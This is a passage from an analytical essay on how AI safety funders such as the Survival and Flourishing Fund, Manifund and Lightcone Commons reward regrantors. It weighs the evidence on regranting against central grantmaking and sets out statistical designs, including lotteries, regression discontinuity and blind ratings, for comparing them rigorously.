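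Speculators are also not penalized for ignoring good projects. The fund guarantees applicants a place in the S-process only if they have received a speculation grant. Evaluators can add others, but a project that all 40 Speculators pass over may never get a valuation. The scores can therefore reveal bad grants, but will miss many of the good projects that Speculators ignored.

### Whose budgets have grown?

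The fund doesn't appear to have published any individual Speculator's budget or scores. Its 2022 announcement lists the recipients and amounts of 24 grants, worth about $1.7 million in total, but not who recommended them. Eighteen Speculators have made their names public, but outsiders cannot match them to grants. As a result, nobody outside the fund can check whether money has moved toward people whose picks later did well.

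The program's growth from $4 million to $20 million doesn't show whether Speculators picked good grants, because Tallinn decides the total and the number of Speculators doubled. The average budget rose from about $200,000 to about $500,000, so a Speculator who started with $200,000 and now has $400,000 has fallen behind the average.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes a typical budget as $400,000 but the average as about $500,000, so a few Speculators may have much larger budgets than the rest. This is only weak evidence that money has moved toward the most successful ones, because both figures are rounded and some Speculators may have started with more.

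### Pay, top-ups and fees elsewhere

The FTX Future Fund paid regrantors partly based on whether it later supported the same projects itself. This gave regrantors more reason to fund projects that could grow than a single paper or course, which might leave the fund nothing to renew however good it was. The fund also topped up the budgets of regrantors who had spent them, but it did so before it could know how most of their grants had turned out.

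Manifund relies on people's judgement rather than a formula, both when donors choose regrantors and when Manifund gives proven ones larger budgets. Donors can consider things a formula would miss, such as a regrantor's published reasons or a project that succeeded years later. But they may also be too impressed by one famous grant or by regrantors who write persuasively.

Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the funding that donors direct through them, and the platform takes another 3% (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. If all of that went through the 15 evaluators at the full rate, they would earn an average of about $27,000 each. Actual fees will be lower, since large donors pay reduced rates and some donors choose projects themselves. Habryka estimates that a first round takes an evaluator at least 60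 to 80 hours.

The fee depends on how much money evaluators direct, and results affect it only if donors notice them and change whom they trust. An evaluator earns $20,000 by persuading donors to grant another $1 million, but nothing by advising them to keep the money until better projects apply. Donors can read the evaluations and watch recorded debates before deciding whom to follow, which should expose some weak reasoning but also helps evaluators who are good at arguing.

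When several donors or evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one evaluator directs $2 million and another directs $1 million, and both want a project to get $90,000. The first contributes $60,000 and the second $30,000. If the second thinks the project should get $120,000, the second evaluator alone pays the extra $30,000. This makes it less tempting to wait for someone else to pay.

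Lightcone Commons' direct grantors get their money back when the next round funds the same project. A successful pick therefore restores the grantor's budget but, unlike Alice's, doesn't automatically increase it. Habryka encourages donors to give more to grantors whose picks rate highly and to refund part of a grant that narrowly misses the cut.

By mid-November 2026 the platform had decided its first round of grants and published a report on them, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. The recipients have had almost no time to use the money, so nobody can yet judge whether the evaluators earned their fees.

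### When the panel is wrong

Both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons reward fast grants according to what later evaluators think of the project, which may differ from how much good it does. The fund acknowledges that grantmakers can best increase their budgets by making grants that the next panel will value highly. They are free to fund other projects, but their budgets will probably shrink if they do.

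Suppose Alice funds a project that is as good as the Beta Institute, but the panel wrongly values her $50,000 grant at $10,000 instead of $33,000. With the same multiplier, she gets $30,000 back, and her budget falls from $200,000 to $180,000. Now suppose Alice and another Speculator start with equal budgets and spend everything they have each round. Alice makes only grants like this one, and the other Speculator makes only grants like the one to the Beta Institute. The other Speculator would have 3.3 times as much as Alice after one round and nearly 11 times as much after two, whatever multiplier Tallinn chose.

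If a committee scores regrantors, they have a reason to ignore what they know but cannot prove, and to fund whatever the committee is likely to approve. This is a serious problem for the argument that regrantors pick better grants because of their local knowledge. The donor gets money to good projects faster, but finds fewer projects that the committee would have missed.

The natural reply is that the later panel knows more, because it can see what the recipient has done with the money, compare the project with many others, and combine several people's judgements. If what Alice noticed was real, some evidence of it should be visible by then. Combining judgements also helps because a single reviewer's score can be unreliable, as the Norwegian reviews showed.

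But the panel may not have much new evidence. The fund's 2026 recommendations came just over five months after the application deadline, and Speculators normally have up to 14 days after a deadline to make their grants. A project funded at the end of those 14 days had less than five months to show results, and the evaluators had to do much of their work before the recommendations came out. The fund settles each impact future only once, so the Speculator gets nothing back if a rejected project proves excellent three years later, which is how long Timaeus took to attract its largest grant.

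Evaluators are also short of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that the fund expects about 30 hours of work from each evaluator, and that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications. That leaves about nine minutes per application, before counting meetings. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated for the fund four times, usually spends longer than the fund expects and still felt "starved for time." According to Habryka, the fund has traditionally assigned at least one evaluator to investigate each application. A Speculator's score may therefore depend heavily on one person's research.

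The panel is not fully independent of the people it scores, either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's 12 evaluators. Five of them, including Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are also on the fund's public list of Speculators. When the fund scores an evaluator's own speculation grant, it removes that evaluator's valuations, but not those of the other Speculators on the panel. Even without favoritism, they may agree with each other because they have similar contacts and beliefs.

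The fund tries to include different points of view. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes a main track with six evaluators and two smaller tracks with three each. One smaller track is for ways to protect freedom from concentrated power, and the other is for ways to use AI to help people with little power. A varied panel makes it harder for a Speculator to score well by copying one group's opinions. But if the panel's members change from year to year, a Speculator's score will also depend on who is on it.

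The fund could settle half of each impact future in the next round and the other half three years later. Speculators who were right early would then recover some of their budgets. However, good judges would have to wait longer for more money, and the later evaluation would be biased towards the panel's first decisions, because a project the panel rejected may have closed for lack of funds, while one it supported could hire staff and produce something.

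### How many grants show skill?

Even a perfectly fair score is weak evidence of a grantmaker's skill when they have made only a few grants. Suppose a quarter of regrantors are excellent, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose also that each grant has a 20% chance of becoming a notable success if an excellent regrantor makes it, and a 10% chance if an ordinary one does.

One regrantor has two successes in ten grants. The chance that an ordinary regrantor would have at least two is

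1 − 0.9¹⁰ − (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) ≈ 26%

Among 40 ordinary regrantors, about ten would have a record at least this good by luck. An excellent regrantor is only about 1.6 times as likely as an ordinary one to have this record, so seeing it raises the chance that this regrantor is excellent from 25% to 34%. The table shows what happens if the same success rate continues.

| Record | Chance an ordinary regrantor does at least this well | Chance this regrantor is excellent |
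|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 10 grants | 26% | 34% |
| 4 in 20 | 13% | 45% |
| 8 in 40 | 4% | 66% |
| 15 in 75 | 0.7% | 90% |

A donor would need to see about 40 of a regrantor's grants before luck became an unlikely explanation for the record, and about 75 to be 90% sure that the regrantor was excellent. If the donor picked the best of 40 regrantors' records, even eight successes in 40 grants would be weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because one or two ordinary regrantors would probably have done as well.

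Few regrantors make nearly that many grants. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, half of the 14 active regrantors made five grants or fewer, and only five made at least ten. Ryan Kidd came closest to 40, with 38, but many of his grants were a few thousand dollars or less for things like conference travel, where it is hard to say what a notable success would be. Joel Becker made 11 grants to only six projects, so his record contains fewer than 11 independent tests. The speculation grants announced in 2022 averaged little more than one per Speculator.

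Even an excellent regrantor has an 11% chance of no successes in ten grants. If the program then cuts their budget to almost nothing, they have little chance to show that they were unlucky. With so little information, a program should change budgets gradually and leave people enough money to recover from a bad start.

The S-process helps a little because evaluators give each grant a value instead of just marking it as a success or failure, so the fund needs fewer grants to learn which Speculators its panel agrees with. These values don't help the fund learn any faster which projects will eventually make AI safer.

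Lightcone Commons could collect more useful evidence from its evaluators. Each one ranks projects by priority, and Habryka asks them to continue the list well beyond what their budgets are likely to cover. In a few years, someone could compare those rankings with how the projects turned out, including projects that only other evaluators funded. An evaluator who ranked 75 projects would give donors 75 judgements to check, even if their own budget paid for only ten.

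## Why no rigorous comparison exists, and what one would need

No rankings like Lightcone Commons' exist for regrantors and central funders. To compare the two rigorously, a researcher would have to measure the results of both groups' grants on the same scale and estimate what would have happened if the other group had made the decisions.

### No agreed measure, and a long wait

Nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the risk from AI, whereas GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a malaria program prevents. People who disagree about the main dangers will also rate the same results differently. Aschenbrenner and Richardson, for example, could agree on every fact about Epoch AI's benchmark and still disagree about whether it did good or harm.

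Reviewers therefore count things like citations, software users, careers and later grants. Each measure favors certain projects. Citation counts, for example, can favor an academic paper with hundreds of citations over a briefing that changes one official's mind but is never cited.

Results also take years. A reviewer of Timaeus would have seen a promising new group after one year, and a merger and a $160 million grant after three, but still could not have said whether the research had made AI safer. Funders also change in the meantime. EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, so a comparison that began in 2023 would already have lost one of its two sides.

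### Missing applicants and shared projects

To count false negatives, a researcher has to know what became of the people a funder turned down. AI safety funders don't appear to track them systematically, and scientific funders often don't either. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of whether applications that divided reviewers later earned more citations, but the study could follow only the 227 applications, out of 2,063, that won funding. The missing applications were especially likely to include those with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubters, the kind that matters most to the case for regranting.

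Anyone can look up the unfunded proposals on Manifund's website and see what the applicants did next, but there is no record of the colleagues a regrantor turns down in informal conversation.

The two sides also consider different proposals, so a higher success rate may only mean that one side funds easier projects.

Projects backed by both regrantors and central funders also make the comparison harder. For example, Manifund's regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both backed Timaeus in 2023. Crediting a shared project to both doesn't help show which picks better grants, but excluding all shared projects removes some of the most successful grants on each side.

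### Why failures stay private

Reviews can also hurt the people they describe. In *Measure is unceasing* (2021), Sempere listed five ways to publish his review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, from sharing every evaluation to sharing only a summary. He chose the summary and two examples because this seemed least risky. He also left out grants whose recipients had told him things without expecting an evaluation.

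This protected the recipients, but it means outsiders can't check his ratings or apply a different definition of success. A comparison with regrantors would require them to do both.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done such a review before him. Part of the reason is that a fund that publishes its failures may lose donations to one that advertises only its successes, and it must also pay for the review. A donor who funds both kinds of grantmaking has more to gain from a comparison. Jaan Tallinn, for example, funds both the S-process and speculation grants, so he could use the result whichever did better.

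### How many grants it would take

Suppose 6% of one side's grants become outstanding successes, against 3% of the other's. The better side is twice as good at finding them, but luck could easily hide the difference in a small sample. The number of grants needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. The comparison should have 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. It should also use the 5% level, so that if the two sides were equally good, it would wrongly report a difference only one time in 20. With p = 0.06 and q = 0.03,

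n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0291) / 0.0009 ≈ 745

Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants. With that many on each side, a researcher would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. At the regrantors' recent average of $14,000 per grant, 745 grants would cost about $10.4 million, twice what they have given since 2023.

| What the researcher compares | Weaker side | Stronger side | Grants needed on each side |
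|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding successes | 3% | 6% | 745 |
| Outstanding successes, larger gap | 3% | 8% | 322 |
| Grants that do at least as well as expected | 48% | 58% | 387 |
| Total value, when a few grants dominate | 3% succeed | 6% succeed | About 6,600 |

The last row is closest to what donors who believe in hits-based giving want to know. It assumes the same success rates of 3% and 6%, but one success in ten is worth 100 points and the rest are worth one point each. The stronger side still does twice as much good on average, but most of the total comes from a handful of grants. If each side made 745 grants, the stronger side would average four or five of the 100-point successes and the weaker side about two. The weaker side would have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting at least as many as the stronger side.

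Scientific research seems to be similarly lopsided. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, followed about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions over two five-year periods. A small fraction of them produced a disproportionate share of the papers and citations. Past performance helped predict later performance, but exceptional contributions were hard to predict even among researchers with strong records.

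A researcher can make the comparison more practical by using a smaller sample and either counting ordinary successes or having judges score each grant on a limited scale. Both methods give less weight to the rare successes that justify hits-based giving.

### Applicants on either side of the funding line

One way to learn what grants achieve is to compare people who barely won one with people who barely missed. The Long-Term Future Fund could have done this in four steps:

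1. Sort past applications by their average score from the fund's managers.
2. Select those just above and just below the score the fund required.
3. Find out what both groups did over the next few years, including with other funders' money.
4. Compare the results, on the assumption that the two groups were about equally promising.

This method, called regression discontinuity, measures counterfactual value directly. If the refused applicants found money elsewhere and did just as well, the grants made little difference.

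Judging by its published figures, the fund considered about 870 applications between January 2022 and April 2023. If a fifth of them scored close to the funding cutoff, there would be almost 90 on each side. That would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 26%, but not a much smaller one. At ten hours per applicant and $100 an hour, the follow-up would cost about $175,000.

The best-known result from such a comparison concerns grant money rather than discoveries. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, reports that scientists who scored just below the cutoff for an important early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less.

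The finding probably applies well to first grants in AI safety, where a refusal may also discourage people from applying again. It suggests that early regrants can matter a lot to the recipient. But it also makes later fundraising a poor measure of how well a grantmaker chose, because two nearly equal applicants can end up with very different amounts. Manifund's figure of a 53-fold return for Timaeus is based on later fundraising.

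Extra government money once let the heart institute of the US National Institutes of Health fund 165 projects it would normally have refused, alongside 458 that met its usual cutoff. Wang reports no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per dollar. If AI safety is similar, professionals' last grants may be almost as good as their earlier ones, which would weaken Manifund's case for moving money to newcomers. However, the institute was choosing among detailed proposals from established scientists, and the Long-Term Future Fund's own examples suggest that the quality of its grants fell faster.

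The main weakness of this design is that it needs scores, which regrantors don't usually give. A researcher could estimate the value of a central fund's borderline grants but would have no similar estimate for regrantors to compare it with. Regrantors would first have to start recording which projects they nearly funded.

### The Future Fund's partly random regrantors

The FTX Future Fund came closest to running a real experiment, because chance partly determined who got a regranting budget and who became a grant recommender without one.

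Parker Whitfill, commenting on the update by Beckstead and colleagues, compared the setup to research on courts, where cases go to strict or lenient judges at random, so economists can measure the effects of strictness. He said the fund could similarly test whether certain kinds of grantmakers, such as those who prefer large grants, choose better grants. Someone would need to assess the applications a few years later, he added, including those the fund had refused.

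The most useful test would compare the people whom chance gave a budget with those whom chance made recommenders. Both groups could draw on their own contacts, but staff had more say over the recommenders' projects. A researcher would need to:

1. Get the original list of people and leave out anyone whom staff placed in a version deliberately.
2. Collect every project that each remaining person proposed, whether or not it got money.
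3. Have evaluators rate the results without knowing which version the person was in.
4. Compare everyone in the two groups, including those who proposed nothing.

Without the last step, the groups would no longer be comparable, because so many regrantors made no grants.

Whitfill's comparison with courts is imperfect because regrantors pick their projects, whereas judges don't pick their defendants. The test wouldn't separate skill at finding projects from skill at judging them, but it would show whether giving someone a budget leads to better grants, which is close to what a donor wants to know.

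The follow-up would be fairly cheap. At the same $1,000 per project, assessing the 168 regrants made by mid-June would cost $168,000, plus the cost of assessing the recommenders' projects. The larger difficulties are that the fund never published the list, its staff have resigned, and FTX's collapse disrupted many of the projects. The result would also be imprecise, because there were a little over 100 regrantors and about half as many recommenders, and only some of them were assigned at random.

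### The same proposals for both sides

A researcher could avoid these problems by asking regrantors and fund managers to judge the same proposals. Suppose they receive 300, and each side picks 60 without seeing the other's choices. If they agree on 30, the researcher would follow the 30 that only the regrantors chose and the 30 that only the managers chose, because proposals that both sides picked or both refused can't show who judges better. The evaluators who rate the results should not know which side picked which project.

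With three judges on each side and half an hour per proposal, the reading would take 900 hours, or $90,000 at $100 an hour. But for each side, collecting 745 projects that only it wanted would take 7,450 proposals, more than four times as many as the Future Fund's open call attracted.

The Dutch Research Council has shown that a funder can split its judges at random in a real competition, in this case for awards of €800,000. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Research on Research Institute, 2025) describes the experiment, in which half of the panelists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full proposal had no detectable effect on how the panelists ranked the applicants.

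The method would be easy to apply to AI safety. The result may also hold there, since both regrantors and fund managers often rely on an applicant's reputation. The result casts doubt on the idea that committees do better because they read proposals more closely, although the study could have missed a small effect.

Hiding applicants' names would make the judges less likely to favor friends, but it would also prevent regrantors from using what they know about people. The experiment should therefore show names to both sides, or compare versions with and without them. Even then, it would not measure regrantors' skill at finding people who never apply.

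### Should one enthusiast be enough?

Some scientific funders let a single reviewer overrule the rest with a "golden ticket". The Villum Foundation in Denmark does this in its Villum Experiment program, which began in 2017. According to CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, reviewers score applications independently without knowing who the applicants are, and each can choose one application for support whatever the others think. This is close to regranting, although a regrantor normally knows the applicant.

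Many unfunded proposals have a lone supporter among their reviewers. Wang cites Swiss data in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. But the published study of Villum's program used interviews and surveys about risk, and did not test whether golden tickets led to better projects being chosen.

Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. He supposed the conference could accept 10% more papers each year and tried several rules for choosing them. He measured each paper's outcome by its citations after two years, as a percentile among that year's submissions. The table shows how much better or worse each rule's choices did than a random draw.

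| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Percentile points against a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score from any one reviewer | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far more positive than the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers by their single most favorable review worked nearly as well as averaging all the reviewers' scores. That is mildly encouraging for regranting, where a project needs only one supporter. But the most favorable review seems to have been useful mainly because the other reviewers tended to agree with it. When one reviewer's score stood out from the rest, the papers did no better than papers chosen by lottery. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough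 to accept. The papers with such a reviewer and those without were cited almost equally often.

The study is large, but its findings apply only partly to regranting. Conference reviewers score the papers they receive, while regrantors choose which people to back and may know them well. A reviewer with only one golden ticket might also save it for a paper they know something about that their score doesn't reflect. And Wang measured average citations, so the lone enthusiasts could still have found more of the rare, hugely successful papers. He also couldn't find citation records for about three in ten of the rejected papers.

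Evidence from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research, is more favorable to individual judgement. Its program directors see reviewers' opinions but make their own choices. Wang cites a 2024 study which found that the directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, with no significant drop in short-term performance. However, the directors are central staff, and the study did not show that their choices were better than what a committee would have picked.

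### Drawing lots

In a funding lottery, the funder rejects clearly weak proposals, approves clearly excellent ones, and draws lots among the rest. The winners and losers of the draw differ only by chance, so a researcher can follow both groups to see what the grants achieved.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have used lotteries. The paper criticizes the usual method, which gives every proposal above a minimum standard the same chance, because a weaker proposal can beat a clearly better one. A funder can reduce this problem by drawing lots only among proposals its judges can't tell apart.

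These lotteries have produced more evidence about how funding works than about which projects succeed. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024) explains that a call with 100 applications might involve 300 applicants and 400 reviews but only ten awards, so reviewers' workload is much easier to study than the quality of funded projects.

*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied a German foundation that drew lots before asking for full proposals. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest and invited 500 full proposals. The researchers estimated that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, against €13.1 million if every willing applicant had written a full proposal. Women made up 47% of the winners, up from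 38% in 2022, when the foundation considered proposals in the order they arrived. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers did not measure whether the projects were better. AI safety applications are often much shorter, so a lottery would probably save less.

Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports on an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, which used a lottery to award grants of €50,000 to €175,000 among anonymous proposals that a jury had judged fundable. Selection depended less on applicants' past citations than in the fund's ordinary program, and citation results varied more. About a quarter of recipients said they had not achieved their original aims. More variation helps a funder seeking hits only if the successes make up for the failures. The program also asked for riskier ideas, so the lottery may not have caused the difference.

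A lottery can also decide who judges each application. Stafford and colleagues sketch a trial in which some medical research proposals go to a committee and others to a lottery. The same plan would work for regrantors:

1. Collect applications in one pool and remove any that are harmful or hopeless.
2. Assign each one at random to a regrantor or a committee, with the same budget per application.
3. Let each side fund whatever it likes from its share.
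4. Have independent evaluators score the results of both sides' grants, and follow the refused applicants too.

Stafford and colleagues calculate that 264 funded projects, half on each side, would give a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If projects typically scored ten points away from the average, this would mean that one side's grants scored four points higher on average. This is far fewer grants than the calculation for outstanding successes requires, because it assumes that the scores aren't dominated by a few projects.

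In their medical example, allocating the grants would take more than seven years, and the final results would arrive around year 17. They suggest that running the trial could cost perhaps £1 million. A trial in AI safety could go faster. At the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 pace of 90 applications a month and its earlier acceptance rate, awarding 264 grants would take about eight months. At the fund's average of $37,000 per grant, the grants would total about $9.8 million, which donors would presumably have given away anyway.

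The trial's weakness is that it sends regrantors applications from strangers. Regrantors could add people they find themselves, but half of those people would then go to the committee, which might reject them. Although some regrantors would dislike that, it would show how often a committee rejects the people regrantors find.

Manifund alone would make too few grants for a rigorous comparison, but some funders of small grants make enough. The British Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000 in its 2025–26 round, about three-quarters as many grants as Manifund's regrantors have made since 2023. It has drawn lots for these awards since 2022 and is working with two independent academics to analyze the results. Larger experimental grants accumulate more slowly. The Volkswagen Foundation's program for bold ideas, which included a lottery, approved 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications between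 2013 and 2021, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*.

### Rating old grants without their labels

The quickest option is to compare grants that regrantors and central funders have already made. A researcher could draw random samples from the public records of Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, matched by year, size and type of project. An assistant would write a short account of what each recipient planned and achieved, without naming the funder. Several judges would then score each account and separately estimate how likely the project was to find money elsewhere.

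Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 100 grants on each side if the scores were perfectly reliable, and more with real scores. If three judges scored each grant and agreed only as much as reviewers at the largest Norwegian funder, the study would need about 210 on each side. At ten hours of work per grant and $100 an hour, it would cost roughly $420,000. It would also need more regrants than the 185 Manifund made before its 2025 cycle, so some of the sample would be too recent to judge well.

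Judges who know the field will recognize projects like Timaeus and may remember who funded them. The researcher could ask the judges to guess each grant's funder after scoring, then check whether the results change when the grants they recognized are excluded. Judges from neighboring fields would recognize fewer projects but might understand them less well.

This design can't show which good projects either side refused, and matching grants by size and type won't remove every difference between regrants and central grants. Donors could still learn from it whether typical regrants look much better or worse than similar central grants. To protect recipients, the researcher could publish only totals and let a second team check the individual scores in private. For future grants, funders could ask recipients to consent to such a review before sending the money.
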